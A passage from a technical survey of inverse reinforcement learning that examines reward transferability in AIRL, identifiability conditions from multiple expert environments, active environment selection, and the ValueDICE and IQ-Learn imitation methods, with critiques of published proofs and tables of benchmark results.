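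The double bonus also distorts the reward. When the learner goes north 64% of the time, the best f is 0.10 for a northern delivery and −0.21 for a southern one, though it should be 0 for both. These nonzero values come from the learner's excess randomness, not the expert's aims.

On robots, the size of the error depends on how α is set. DSAC adjusts α to bring the policy's entropy towards −1 per action dimension, which corresponds to Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.09 (ignoring any limits on the actions). If the expert is noisier than that, α can shrink towards zero and the error disappears, but if the expert is more precise, the entropy bonus keeps the learner too noisy.

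Arnob's best variant and OPIRL both leave −log π out of the reward, so neither counts the entropy bonus twice. This may partly explain why Arnob's choice of reward mattered so much.

### Faster imitation, worse transfer

In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and Zhou (2024) trained AIRL with SAC and with PPO for 1.5 million steps in two point mazes and 3 million on the ant, using five seeds. SAC-AIRL learned much faster and reached higher returns than PPO-AIRL. In a later version of the preprint, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found the same on Swimmer, Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, where SAC-AIRL came close to the expert. They stress that SAC needs several policy updates in each round of training.

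Transfer gave the opposite result. Zhang and colleagues tested five pairs of environments:

| Group | Reward learned in | New policy trained in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PointMaze-Right | PointMaze-Left |
| 2 | PointMaze-Right | PointMaze-Multi, a more complicated maze |
| 3 | PointMaze-Double | PointMaze-Multi |
| 4 | Normal ant | Disabled ant |
| 5 | Normal ant | Ant with legs twice as long |

For each pair, they learned the reward with PPO-AIRL or SAC-AIRL and then trained a new policy on it with PPO or SAC, using five seeds. They also ran OPIRL, transferred a behaviour-cloned policy, and trained SAC on the true reward for reference. Learning the reward with PPO and retraining with SAC did best in all five groups, and came close to training on the true reward. Policies retrained on SAC-AIRL rewards did badly with either algorithm.

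Testing all four combinations was a good design because either stage can cause a transfer to fail. PPO-AIRL's reward with PPO retraining stood out only in group 1. The same kind of reward worked elsewhere with SAC, so much of the failure in the other groups must have come from the retraining. Earlier scores on the disabled ant also suggest that the choice of retraining algorithm matters. Trained on the true reward, SAC reached 1,089 in Arnob's experiments, while TRPO had reached 315.5 in Fu and colleagues' original ones. Some of the poor transfer scores in this literature may therefore have been ordinary reinforcement-learning failures.

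The hybrid loses most of the saving in environment steps that motivated the use of SAC. Zhang and colleagues count the reward as learned only after 4 million steps in the mazes and 9 million on the ant, compared with 500,000 steps for OPIRL's reward. The ant's reward was still changing at 4 million steps. Once the reward counted as learned, the results were stable. They tested five randomly chosen checkpoints from the next million steps, plus the last one, and all transferred well.

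It also used far more expert data than most methods in this field. The demonstration buffer held a million transitions, about 5,000 times the 200 that DAC learned from. An ablation with 10,000 transitions also transferred well, but that is still 50 times as many as DAC used. Nobody has shown that the hybrid works with a handful of trajectories.

The poor OPIRL baseline is harder to reconcile with Hoshino and colleagues' own results. The experiments differ in their demonstrations, tuning and target environments, so they do not show which account is right. But they make it doubtful that off-policy training always prevents learning a transferable reward.

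Puzzlingly, the hybrid's printed algorithm passes on the log-odds reward, f − log π, instead of g, the part of f that is meant to transfer. At AIRL's intended equilibrium, the log-odds reward would be zero, so a new agent could learn nothing from it. Either the experiments used g, or PPO-AIRL had not fully converged. If the experiments used the log-odds reward, the ranking would have a simple explanation, because the better SAC-AIRL imitated the expert, the less reward it would have left to transfer.

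### Two explanations that do not hold up

Zhang and Zhou blame SAC's entropy term. Their theorem assumes that the true reward r depends only on the state, and that SAC-AIRL finds a state-only reward r′ with the same optimal policy. It concludes that

r′(s) = r(s) + γE[u(s′)] − u(s) + γα E[log π(a′|s′)]

where u is the state-dependent difference between the two Q-functions. The last term contains the policy, and the policy depends on the dynamics, so they conclude that SAC-AIRL cannot separate the reward from the dynamics.

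That term appears because the proof uses the standard Bellman equation, which has no entropy bonus, for the true reward and the soft Bellman equation for the learned reward. Zhang and Zhou defend this as the agent's view during training, and say that Fu and colleagues' theorem relies on the standard equation. But Fu and colleagues' published proof uses the soft equation for both rewards, and then the extra term cancels.

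The mixed assumptions also conflict with each other. An expert who is optimal without an entropy bonus normally takes the best action with certainty, so log π is log 1 = 0 and the extra term vanishes. SAC cannot reproduce such an expert exactly with finite rewards. PPO-AIRL's log-odds reward also already includes the entropy bonus, contrary to the argument's assumption. The difference is that PPO-AIRL counts the bonus once and SAC-AIRL counts it twice.

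The expert and learner may still be mismatched in practice. Zhang and Zhou used SAC agents as experts but collected the demonstrations with a standard deviation of only 0.01, presumably in the actions, so the experts were much less random than a typical SAC learner. However, if this mismatch or the double bonus badly distorted the reward, imitation would probably suffer too, and SAC-AIRL imitated the experts well.

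Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the entropy argument with one about variance. They say that off-policy algorithms weight each update by the ratio π(a|s)/π_b(a|s), where π_b is the policy that collected the data. The ratio varies when the two policies differ, which makes the updates noisier than on-policy ones. They argue that this noise disrupts AIRL's delicate reward recovery.

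Standard SAC uses no such ratio. Its Q-update takes the stored action as an input and draws the next action from the current policy, so it needs no reweighting. Zhang and colleagues instead analyse a Q-learning update, which takes a maximum over next actions, and multiply it by a ratio that one-step Q-learning does not need either. Their proof then uses a formula for the variance of a product that holds only when the factors are independent, but both factors here depend on the same action. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the experiments, where SAC-AIRL learned faster than PPO-AIRL and performed better at the end.

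An experiment without the entropy term could have helped separate these explanations. Zhang and colleagues tried TD3, which is off-policy and has no entropy bonus, but its results in the maze varied widely across ten seeds even in plain imitation. They attribute this to vanishing gradients. TD3 also lacks the action probabilities that AIRL's discriminator needs.

The more plausible causes are the double bonus, the possible use of the log-odds reward for transfer, and stale data in the discriminator, whose formula assumes samples from the current policy. A useful test would give SAC the reward αf, train the discriminator only on fresh data, and transfer g. If the reward still failed to transfer, off-policy policy learning would be a much more likely cause.

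### A condition on the wrong matrix

The same papers also try to replace decomposability, Fu and colleagues' requirement that all states be linked, with something easier to check. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities between states when the agent follows the expert's policy, and I the identity matrix. Zhang and colleagues claim that the reward is determined up to a constant if and only if

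rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

Their derivation starts correctly from the equation in the proof of Theorem 5.1, where the learned and true rewards differ by b(s) = γE[u(s′)|s,a] − u(s) for every action a. They then average over the expert's actions to get the linear system (γP − I)u = b. They argue that if the only solutions with b = 0 are constant, u must be constant.

But b is unknown and may not be zero. Every action must give the same b, which restricts u. Averaging discards this constraint, so any u then solves the system for some b.

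The discount factor causes a separate problem. For any γ below 1, γP − I is invertible, so its rank is |S| rather than the |S| − 1 that the theorem requires. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by letting γ approach 1, but the condition still fails for an agent with γ = 0.99.

When γ equals 1, the condition means only that the expert's policy leads to a single closed group of states, which the agent cannot leave after entering. The courier's environment meets the condition because every trip finishes in the same end state. The two-state coin toss, with a rank of 1, also meets it. But the expert's behaviour does not determine the reward in either case, so the condition is not sufficient.

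It isn't necessary either, as an example from Zhang and Zhou can show. Of its three states, the two outer ones lead only to themselves, and the middle one leads to each of the three with probability 1/3. The rank of P − I is 1 instead of 2, so they conclude that the reward is not determined. But suppose the middle state has three actions, each leading to a different state with certainty, and the expert chooses among them equally often. Every action must give the same b, so u has the same value in all three states and the reward is determined up to a constant. If instead every action in the middle state leads to a random one of the three, u is unconstrained and the reward is not determined.

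Both versions have the same P, so no condition on P alone can distinguish them. The answer depends on what each action does separately. Kang's criterion accounts for each action and gives the right answer in both cases.

### Random matrices and real robots

In practice nobody knows P for a robot, so Zhang and colleagues ask whether a typical large P would satisfy their condition. They draw each row at random from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which treats every set of transition probabilities as equally likely. This is equivalent to drawing |S| independent exponential random numbers and dividing each by their sum.

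With many states, every entry of P is close to zero, and P acts almost like the matrix whose entries are all 1/|S|. Subtracting I from that uniform matrix leaves one singular value of 0 and |S| − 1 singular values of 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that P's random deviations from the uniform matrix are small enough that, with high probability, all but one of the singular values of P − I lie within roughly |S|^(−1/4) of 1. The rank, which is the number of nonzero singular values, is therefore |S| − 1. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states gave the same result. They conclude that AIRL's framework is sound in large environments and that the training algorithm must cause the poor transfer.

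This assumes that an agent can jump from any state to any other in a single step, but in a maze it can only reach nearby positions. On a grid of 900 cells where the agent can move in four directions or stay put, at least 895 of the 900 entries in each row of the transition matrix are zero. The proof allows for obstacles only if they amount to a change of low rank. Limiting movement to neighbouring cells is not a small correction, because it affects every row. Zhang and colleagues also found that the singular values moved away from 1 as they widened the barriers. They list stronger prior knowledge about the environment as future work.

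Even in the dense random world, where singular values are near 1, the reward can be hard to recover. Suppose each action has its own random row. A calculation for this report shows that, with 900 states, the expected value of u after one action typically differs from its expected value after another by only about 5% of u's spread across states. The gap shrinks as the number of states grows. Actions then barely influence where the agent goes, as in the coin toss, so the expert's choices contain very little information about which states it prefers. An exact policy might still determine the reward, but a finite set of demonstrations would give a very noisy estimate.

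## Demonstrations from several environments: when they determine the reward

AIRL makes up for missing information by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. The alternative is to collect that information by observing experts who have the same reward but act under different dynamics. Two environments can be enough to determine any reward up to a constant, but only if they differ in the right way. When demonstrations are limited, the size of the difference also matters.

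### What one expert leaves open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe exactly which rewards fit a single entropy-regularized expert. Pick any number v(s) for each state. With a temperature of 1, the reward

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

makes the expert's policy π optimal and makes v its soft value function. No other rewards fit, so the missing number for each state is v(s), and even unlimited demonstrations do not reveal it. Setting every v(s) to zero gives the reward log π from earlier.

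Experts with a deadline are an exception. If every episode lasts a fixed number of steps, the expert's policy changes as time runs out. With one step left, the expert's choice depends only on the immediate reward and the known value of the final state, while earlier choices also depend on where a step leads. Kim and colleagues showed in 2021 that these policy changes can determine the reward up to a constant in deterministic environments, provided the reward doesn't change over time. For instance, it is enough that the expert can stay in its starting state, can reach every state within d steps, and acts for at least d + 1 steps. Cao and colleagues extend the result to random dynamics, where different sequences of actions must also lead to sufficiently different mixtures of visited states.

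### Adding a second environment

Before the landslide, the courier goes north 71% of the time, so a northern delivery is worth 1 more than a southern one. Suppose someone also records the courier after the landslide, when taking the north road means returning home without making a delivery. The courier now goes south 71% of the time, so a southern delivery must be worth 1 more than nothing. If only deliveries earn rewards, the rewards are 2 for north and 1 for south. Rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 also fit the first environment perfectly, but they predict that the courier takes the closed road 61% of the time, instead of the observed 29%.

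In general, each expert's policy gives one expression for the same reward, with its own unknown values v⁰ or v¹. Setting the two expressions equal gives an equation for every state and action:

v⁰(s) − γE⁰[v⁰(s′)] − v¹(s) + γE¹[v¹(s′)] = log π¹(a|s) − log π⁰(a|s)

The observer knows the right-hand side. There are |S||A| equations for 2|S| unknowns, so two actions per state can be enough to determine v⁰, and the first formula then gives the reward.

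Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this works, up to a constant, if and only if

rank([E − γP⁰, E − γP¹]) = 2|S| − 1

The symbols have the following meanings:

- P⁰ and P¹ are the transition laws of the two environments. Each is a matrix with a row for every state-action pair and a column for every next state.
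- E has the same shape and contains a 1 wherever the row's state is the column's state, and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying E by v gives each state-action pair the value of its own state.
- γ is the discount factor and |S| the number of states.
- The square brackets place the two matrices side by side, which makes 2|S| columns. The rank is the number of columns that are not combinations of the others.

Multiplying E − γP⁰ by v gives v(s) − γE⁰[v(s′)], which is potential-based shaping. The columns of E − γP⁰ therefore span the reward changes that leave the first expert's behaviour the same, and those of E − γP¹ do this for the second expert. Adding a constant to the reward changes neither expert's behaviour, so the rank cannot exceed 2|S| − 1. It reaches this value when no other change leaves both experts' behaviour the same. Unlike the single-matrix condition proposed for SAC-AIRL, this condition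 uses a matrix with a separate row for each action.

For the courier, the combined matrix has eight columns and needs a rank of 7, but its rank is only 5. The south road leads to the same depot in both environments, so we cannot tell from the recordings whether the courier values the delivery or the drive there. We also cannot detect a bonus for being at the fork, because the courier would get it whatever it did. The landslide was enough earlier only because we assumed that all rewards come from deliveries.

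Random environments meet the rank condition much more easily. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. The condition also held on a grid of 100 cells when the two experts faced different amounts of random movement.

### Rewards that no expert reveals

Some rewards cannot be recovered from demonstrations, however many environments one adds. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the state changes independently of the agent and the rest of the state. For example, if the weather changes independently of the courier, no demonstration can show whether the courier enjoys sunshine.

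Often this ambiguity is harmless, because an agent that cannot influence the weather will act the same either way. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a second rank condition, which determines whether every reward that fits the observed experts also gives the right policy in a particular new environment. They tested it on a grid with random wind, with the wind's direction included in the state. Once they had experts from four environments with different winds, adding more experts gave no further information. The reward was still ambiguous, but an agent trained on the recovered reward acted optimally under new wind patterns.

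A model of a firm's investments gave a similar result. It had 400 states, each of which included a productivity level the firm could not control. Two experts gave a rank of 552, below the required 799, yet any reward that fitted both experts would also predict the firm's behaviour when productivity was much more volatile. When Rolland and colleagues assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, existing capital and new investment), the two experts determined the weights exactly.

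### When the condition holds but the reward is wrong

These results assume that the observer knows each expert's policy exactly. Cao and colleagues warned that errors in estimated policies could have a large effect when the equations are close to degenerate. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which the learned reward is the exact opposite of the true one.

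There are two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also called 0 and 1. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, and γ is 0.9. In the first environment, every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.75. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 leads back to state 0 with probability 0.25 + β.

The first expert's actions have no effect, so it chooses at random, as in the earlier coin toss, and would do the same if the reward were reversed. The second expert can influence the next state only from state 0, where action 1 gives a slightly better chance of reaching state 1. With the reversed reward, it would slightly prefer action 0.

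The rank is 3 = 2|S| − 1 for every β above zero, so exact policies determine the reward. The next table shows how informative the second expert's behaviour in state 0 is. Its fourth column gives the approximate number of observed choices needed there to tell the two rewards apart with 95% reliability.

| β | Expert takes action 0 | With reversed reward | Choices needed | Second principal angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
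| 0.01 | 49.8% | 50.2% | 130,000 | 0.4° |
| 0.1 | 47.6% | 52.4% | 1,200 | 3.8° |
| 0.75 | 28.6% | 76.7% | 10 | 35.8° |

At β = 0.1, the second expert's return under the reversed reward is only about 0.013 below the best possible. An algorithm that searches for a reward under which both experts are nearly optimal could easily accept the reversed one.

The mistake becomes expensive in a third environment, where action 0 in state 0 keeps the agent there and everything else leads permanently to state 1. An agent with the true reward leaves state 0 with probability 79% at each step, but one with the reversed reward leaves with probability 4%. Starting from state 0, the second agent's true return, including the entropy bonus, is 5.9 instead of 15.5. Half of all episodes start there, so the average loss is 4.81. (The paper's formula for this environment names the wrong state, but its figure of 4.81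 matches the environment described here.)

Determining the reward depends on how the effects of the actions differ. For small β, the actions have almost no effect in either training environment, even though one usually leads to state 0 and the other to state 1.

### Measuring the difference with angles

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with principal angles, which generalize the angle between two planes. Each environment has a space of undetectable reward changes, spanned by the columns of E − γP. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one space and a direction in the other, and it is always zero because both spaces contain the constant reward functions. The second principal angle, θ₂, is the smallest such angle when both directions must be perpendicular to the constant one. It is above zero exactly when the rank condition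 holds, and its size measures how far the two spaces are from sharing a second direction.

Suppose that, under the learned reward, each expert's return is within ε̂ of the best possible. Then an agent trained on this reward in any new environment with the same states and actions loses at most

ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

in true return. Both the loss and ε̂ include the entropy bonus. The constants η and σ depend on the regularization, the discount factor and the range of rewards. The proof has four steps:

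1. If an expert is nearly optimal for the learned reward, that reward lies within √(2ε̂/σ) of the true one, ignoring shaping in that expert's environment.
2. The acceptable rewards therefore form a thin band for each expert, and the two bands cross at the angle θ₂.
3. Apart from constants, every reward in the overlap is within √(2ε̂/σ) / sin(θ₂/2) of the true one. The smaller the angle, the longer the overlap.
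4. Two rewards at distance x give policies whose returns differ by at most x²/(2η), which produces the bound.

In the example, dividing by sin²(θ₂/2) multiplies the error by about 900 at β = 0.1 and by about 98,000 at β = 0.01. With Shannon entropy, the usual regularizer, the other constants include a factor of exp(20), or almost 500 million, for the example's discount factor and reward range. Tsallis entropy avoids this exponential factor. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that the bound describes a worst case and that better constants may be possible. The bound is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting a loss.

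They also give an algorithm for finding a suitable reward from K experts. It repeatedly trains a policy in every environment and raises the reward for what the experts do more often than those policies. The number of demonstrations needed from each expert grows in proportion to K/ε̂², and the number of rounds in proportion to K²/ε̂². In tests on a grid where the wind blew from a different direction for each of two experts, stronger wind increased θ₂ and improved transfer to new conditions. These tests used between 1,000 and a million demonstrations, far more than the handful common in adversarial imitation.

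Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward learned in only one environment still transfers approximately to new dynamics if the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics is small. This angle is always small when the two transition laws are close enough.

### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

If some environments reveal more about the reward than others, the choice of environments matters. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) showed that an observer who can design any environment needs only about log(d/ε) of them to determine a reward on d states to within ε. But a laboratory can usually choose only from a limited set, such as a few object weights or road conditions.

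Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this case with an algorithm that picks an environment in each of n rounds and records m expert trajectories there. It first cycles through all environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. After that, it calculates how strongly the expert's behaviour in each environment would respond to changes in the reward, and picks the environment where behaviour would respond most to the changes about which the data so far contain the least information.

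After the warm-up, and as long as m is not too large, the loss in the worst of the available environments is at most of order

d* · d_U / (nm)

apart from logarithmic factors. Here d_U is the number of independent reward directions that at least one available environment reveals, and d* is a similar number that also reflects how noisy the demonstrations are. The loss falls in proportion to the number of trajectories. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up, whereas the corresponding bound for cycling through them throughout has that number in place of d_U.

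An environment outside the set adds error from reward directions that none of the available environments reveals. More demonstrations from the same environments cannot reduce this error.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method got 100 expert trajectories, and those that used several environments had ten available. The table gives the largest loss over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. In the "uniform" sets, all pairs of environments differed by similar amounts, while in the "mixed" sets some environments were nearly redundant and others isolated.

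| Method | Uniform set | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling through all ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL's reward from one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

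On the uniform sets, using several environments helped far more than actively choosing which ones to use. Active choice helped mainly on the mixed sets. With only one environment, a learned reward transferred worse than a copied policy, so learning a reward does not automatically help in new conditions. GAIL's reward did worst, as one would expect, because its discriminator is meant to end up uninformative.

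On a set of 100 random mazes, active choice without a warm-up needed 20 trajectories to match cycling with 100. It often picked mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach are equally good. The version without a warm-up performed best in these tests, but the proof does not cover it.

### Separating reward errors from errors about the new environment

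Even a well-determined reward contains estimation errors, and training in the new environment adds more. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) analyses how these errors combine when the agent must learn from recorded data alone. The data are expert demonstrations from a source environment and ordinary transitions, without rewards, from a target environment.

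They do not resolve the shaping ambiguity. They choose one reward by assuming what a reference policy's average reward is in every state, for example that "no treatment" has a reward of zero. The economists discussed earlier do the same, and take the same risk.

The usual modular approach learns the reward first and then treats it as fixed. To a first approximation, its error in the target's Q-function has three parts:

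- error in the estimated dynamics of the source environment, which distorts the learned reward;
- error left over because the algorithm solved the source's Bellman equation imperfectly, which also distorts the reward;
- error in the estimated dynamics of the target environment.

The coupled approach solves the equations for both environments as one minimax problem. Its target equation then contains a correction that calculates and cancels the change in the reward that the leftover source error would cause. This removes the second part to first order and leaves the other two. But the joint problem is larger, so Hao and colleagues do not claim that the coupled approach always performs better on limited data.

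They compared the approaches on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, using 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes. At the lowest target temperature, coupling reduced the mean squared error of the target Q-function from 5.41 to 3.17, and that of the state values from 83.4 to 6.7. The policies' regret, the return they lost relative to the best policy, fell by only about 2%, from 0.171 to 0.168, because the estimates without coupling already ranked the treatments mostly correctly.

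### How far the guarantees reach

| Result | Rewards | Environments | Expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolland and colleagues | any, or weighted sums of features | finite, with known or estimated dynamics | exact policies |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | any within a bounded set | finite, with simulators for training | a finite sample |
| Villin and colleagues | weighted sums of known features | finite, with simulators for training | a finite sample |
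| Hao and colleagues | any, given the reference reward | finitely many actions, with dynamics estimated from recordings | exact policy in the main analysis |

Small errors in the estimated dynamics can raise the rank of the matrix used to test the condition, so the condition may seem to hold when it doesn't. Rolland and colleagues therefore check the matrix's second-smallest singular value, which would be zero with exact dynamics if the condition failed. If the value computed from the estimated dynamics is larger than γ√(2|A|) times the estimation error, the true dynamics also satisfy the condition. The estimation error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of sampled transitions.

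All four results assume that the experts share one reward and choose actions according to a model with a known regularization strength. Villin and colleagues, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, allow for experts who deviate from the model, which adds an error term. Neither covers the continuous states of a simulated robot or a reward computed by a neural network. Villin and colleagues suggest using a network's last hidden layer as the features but have not tested this.

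### Several environments or a state-only reward

AIRL's single-environment theorem assumes a reward that depends only on the state, and deterministic dynamics with linked states. Using several environments removes the restriction on the reward but requires more varied demonstrations. The two approaches are closely related. Rolland and colleagues consider two experts in the same environment who differ only in their discount factors. These experts determine an arbitrary reward exactly when a single expert would determine a state-only reward, and Kang's criterion is the condition in both cases.

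The state-only assumption requires less data when it is true, but many rewards include a penalty for acting. In the investment model, the firm pays for each new investment, and a state-only reward cannot represent that cost. Demonstrations from two environments could reveal it, provided that the expert can operate in both and the environments differ enough. Small changes in friction or weight may satisfy the rank condition but still leave θ₂ tiny.

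One can also combine the approaches. A second environment where the agent can choose to stay put would determine the state-only reward that was ambiguous in the coin-toss example. The natural extension of AIRL, which none of these papers trains, would be a discriminator with one reward g for all environments and a separate shaping term h for each, because the experts share a reward but not a value function.

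## IQ-Learn: reading the reward from a value function without an adversary

AIRL trains its policy, its reward g and its shaping term h as separate functions, although theory ties them together. Under the soft model, a Q-function already determines the policy, exp(Q − V), and rearranging the second soft equation turns the same Q-function into a reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)]

IQ-Learn, short for inverse soft Q-learning, trains only a Q-function and computes the policy and reward from it. It therefore needs no discriminator, and when actions are discrete, it replaces the two-player game with a single maximization. The recovered reward is still subject to the shaping ambiguity.

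### ValueDICE and the need for fresh data

DAC saved environment steps by comparing the expert with the replay buffer instead of the current policy, which changed what training aims at. ValueDICE, the method of *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, keeps the original aim but rewrites it so that no term needs data from the current policy. It starts from a formula for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two occupancies, scaled here to sum to one:

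−KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E) = min over x: log E_expert[exp x(s,a)] − E_π[x(s,a)]

The best x is log(ρ_π/ρ_E), up to a constant. Demonstrations supply the first expectation, but the second needs fresh data. ValueDICE therefore expresses x through another function, ν:

x(s,a) = ν(s,a) − γE[ν(s′,a′)], with a′ drawn from π

Over an episode these terms cancel in pairs, as they do in potential-based shaping, and only the first survives:

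E_π[x(s,a)] = (1 − γ) E[ν(s₀,a₀)]

The objective now requires only demonstrations, starting states, and actions sampled from π, with no interaction with the environment. At the optimum, ν is the Q-function for the cost log(ρ_π/ρ_E), so the policy improves by choosing actions with low ν. Training is still a two-player game, since ν minimizes the objective and π maximizes it.

ValueDICE's gradients are biased when estimated from small batches, because its objective takes the logarithm of an average. The objective also takes the exponential of an average over next states, which adds a second bias. Chang and colleagues note that this one disappears only when transitions are deterministic. ValueDICE also mixes 10% replay data into both sides of the comparison. Matching the expert perfectly remains optimal, which DAC does not guarantee, but Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) object in *SoftDICE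 for Imitation Learning* that the mixture still changes the matching problem.

With one expert trajectory, ValueDICE matched or beat DAC on every MuJoCo task tested except Walker2d. It also beat behaviour cloning without taking any environment steps.

### When ValueDICE amounts to cloning

That last result looked odd, because in the worst case no method without access to the environment can do much better than cloning. Li, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking ValueDice*, explain that without such access the objective refers only to states in the demonstrations, so it gives no guidance in other states. They prove that for finite problems with γ = 0, the cloned policy is one of ValueDICE's optimal solutions. For a related distance, the sum of absolute differences between occupancies, they prove that the cloned policy is the only optimal solution when there is a single trajectory.

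Li and colleagues attribute ValueDICE's advantage to regularization. When they added weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, cloning nearly matched the expert from one trajectory. ValueDICE did poorly without its own regularizer. Regularization can't be the whole explanation, since the original experiments gave the cloned policy the same regularizer as ValueDICE's policy. Li and colleagues' cloned policy also outputs a single action instead of a distribution, and they found that learning a distribution could hurt cloning badly.

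MuJoCo tasks suit cloning because their transitions are almost deterministic and their episodes start in similar states. A clone that copies one complete trajectory closely is unlikely to leave it. When Li and colleagues kept only one step in twenty from ten trajectories, ValueDICE failed even with access to the environment, while DAC still worked. They suspect that ValueDICE does worse because it lacks a target network, the slowly changing copy that stabilizes DAC's Q-functions.

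### From two players to one function

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, start from maximum-entropy IRL with a penalty ψ on the reward:

max over r, min over π: E_expert[r(s,a)] − E_π[r(s,a)] − H(π) − ψ(r)

They eliminate the policy in four steps.

1. For a fixed policy, each reward has exactly one soft Q-function, and each Q-function has exactly one reward. Searching over Q therefore loses nothing.
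2. With r written in terms of Q, the learner's expected reward plus its entropy reduces to (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)], by the same cancellation that ValueDICE uses.
3. For a fixed Q, the best policy is exp(Q − V), where V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a).
4. Substituting this policy leaves a problem in Q alone:

max over Q: E_expert[φ(Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)])] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)]

The first term raises the implied reward of the expert's actions. The second holds down the value of the starting states, so Q cannot rise everywhere. The function φ contains the penalty and is usually φ(r) = r − cr², which makes training minimize a χ² divergence between the occupancies.

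The solution is unique when there are finitely many states and actions and the Q-function can take any values. The proof that the objective is concave, and so has no local maxima below the global one, assumes that φ never decreases, but the quadratic φ decreases once r exceeds 1/(2c). Garg and colleagues show that the solution lies below this point and is still unique, but acknowledge that the objective behaves less well elsewhere. If a neural network represents the Q-function, the objective is not concave in the network's weights, whichever φ is used.

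The penalty also keeps the learner from matching the expert exactly. At the solution, the reward is

r = (1/(2c)) · (1 − ρ_π/ρ_E)

which would be zero everywhere after a perfect match, and a learner with no reward would choose at random. For the courier with c = 0.5, the learner settles at 65% north instead of the expert's 71%. With c = 0.05 it reaches 70%.

When actions are continuous, as in robot control, IQ-Learn cannot sum exp Q over all of them, so it uses SAC and trains an explicit policy. It alternates between two updates. The first improves Q on the objective above, estimating V(s) as the average of Q − log π over actions sampled from the policy. The second is SAC's usual policy update, which moves π towards exp(Q − V). This brings back a second network, but its target is known, whereas ValueDICE's policy follows the gradient of the min-max objective.

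The derivation sets the temperature to 1, but the MuJoCo experiments used 0.01. *RIZE* (2025) restates the reward formula for any temperature by multiplying log π by the temperature.

Data from old policies also do less harm in IQ-Learn than in DAC. IQ-Learn estimates the starting-state term by averaging V(s) − γV(s′) over transitions, half from the replay buffer and half from the expert. In theory this average is the same for every policy's discounted occupancy, so it doesn't matter which policy gathered the data.

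### Scores from one demonstration

The main robot experiments used one complete demonstration.

| Task | GAIL | DAC | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,305 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,080 | 4,081 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker2d | 4,014 | 4,108 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,438 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 381 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

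IQ-Learn came close to the expert on every task, but its lead over the baselines is less certain. DAC scored only 381 on the humanoid in Garg and colleagues' experiments, while Hoshino and colleagues got 5,225 from it with one demonstration and a million steps. Garg and colleagues trained every method until it converged, so their table is weak evidence of how many environment steps each method needs. The table also omits behaviour cloning, which Li and colleagues found could nearly match the expert from one complete trajectory. Arulkumaran and Lillrank's 2021 comparison, which tuned its methods equally, included neither IQ-Learn nor ValueDICE.

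IQ-Learn outperformed behavioral cloning in a small constructed example where a random transition sometimes puts the learner in a state that the single demonstration never visits. Cloning has no example to follow there and scored 54 out of 100, while IQ-Learn used its own experience to return to the demonstrated path and scored 100. SQIL, which uses fixed rewards of 1 and 0, also scored 100.

On Atari games, with 20 demonstrations, IQ-Learn converged in about 300,000 environment steps, while GAIL and ValueDICE still played almost at random after a million. IQ-Learn scored 807 on Space Invaders, where the expert scored 823, and 3,025 on BeamRider, where the expert scored 4,295. These results are much better than Tucker and colleagues' with AIRL on Enduro, though the games differ. The advertised threefold saving in steps compares IQ-Learn with Q-learning on the true reward, not with another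 imitation method.

### Why the reward stays tied to its environment

Garg and colleagues also compared the learned rewards with the true ones and found correlations of 0.99 on Hopper, 0.86 on HalfCheetah and 0.67 on Pong. However, the Hopper figure is based on totals over whole episodes, where shaping terms almost cancel, so this test cannot detect the ambiguity that matters most for transfer. GAIL's reward reached 0.90 on the same test, although it should become uninformative once imitation succeeds. Even a constant positive reward, which is a survival bonus, would correlate with Hopper's return.

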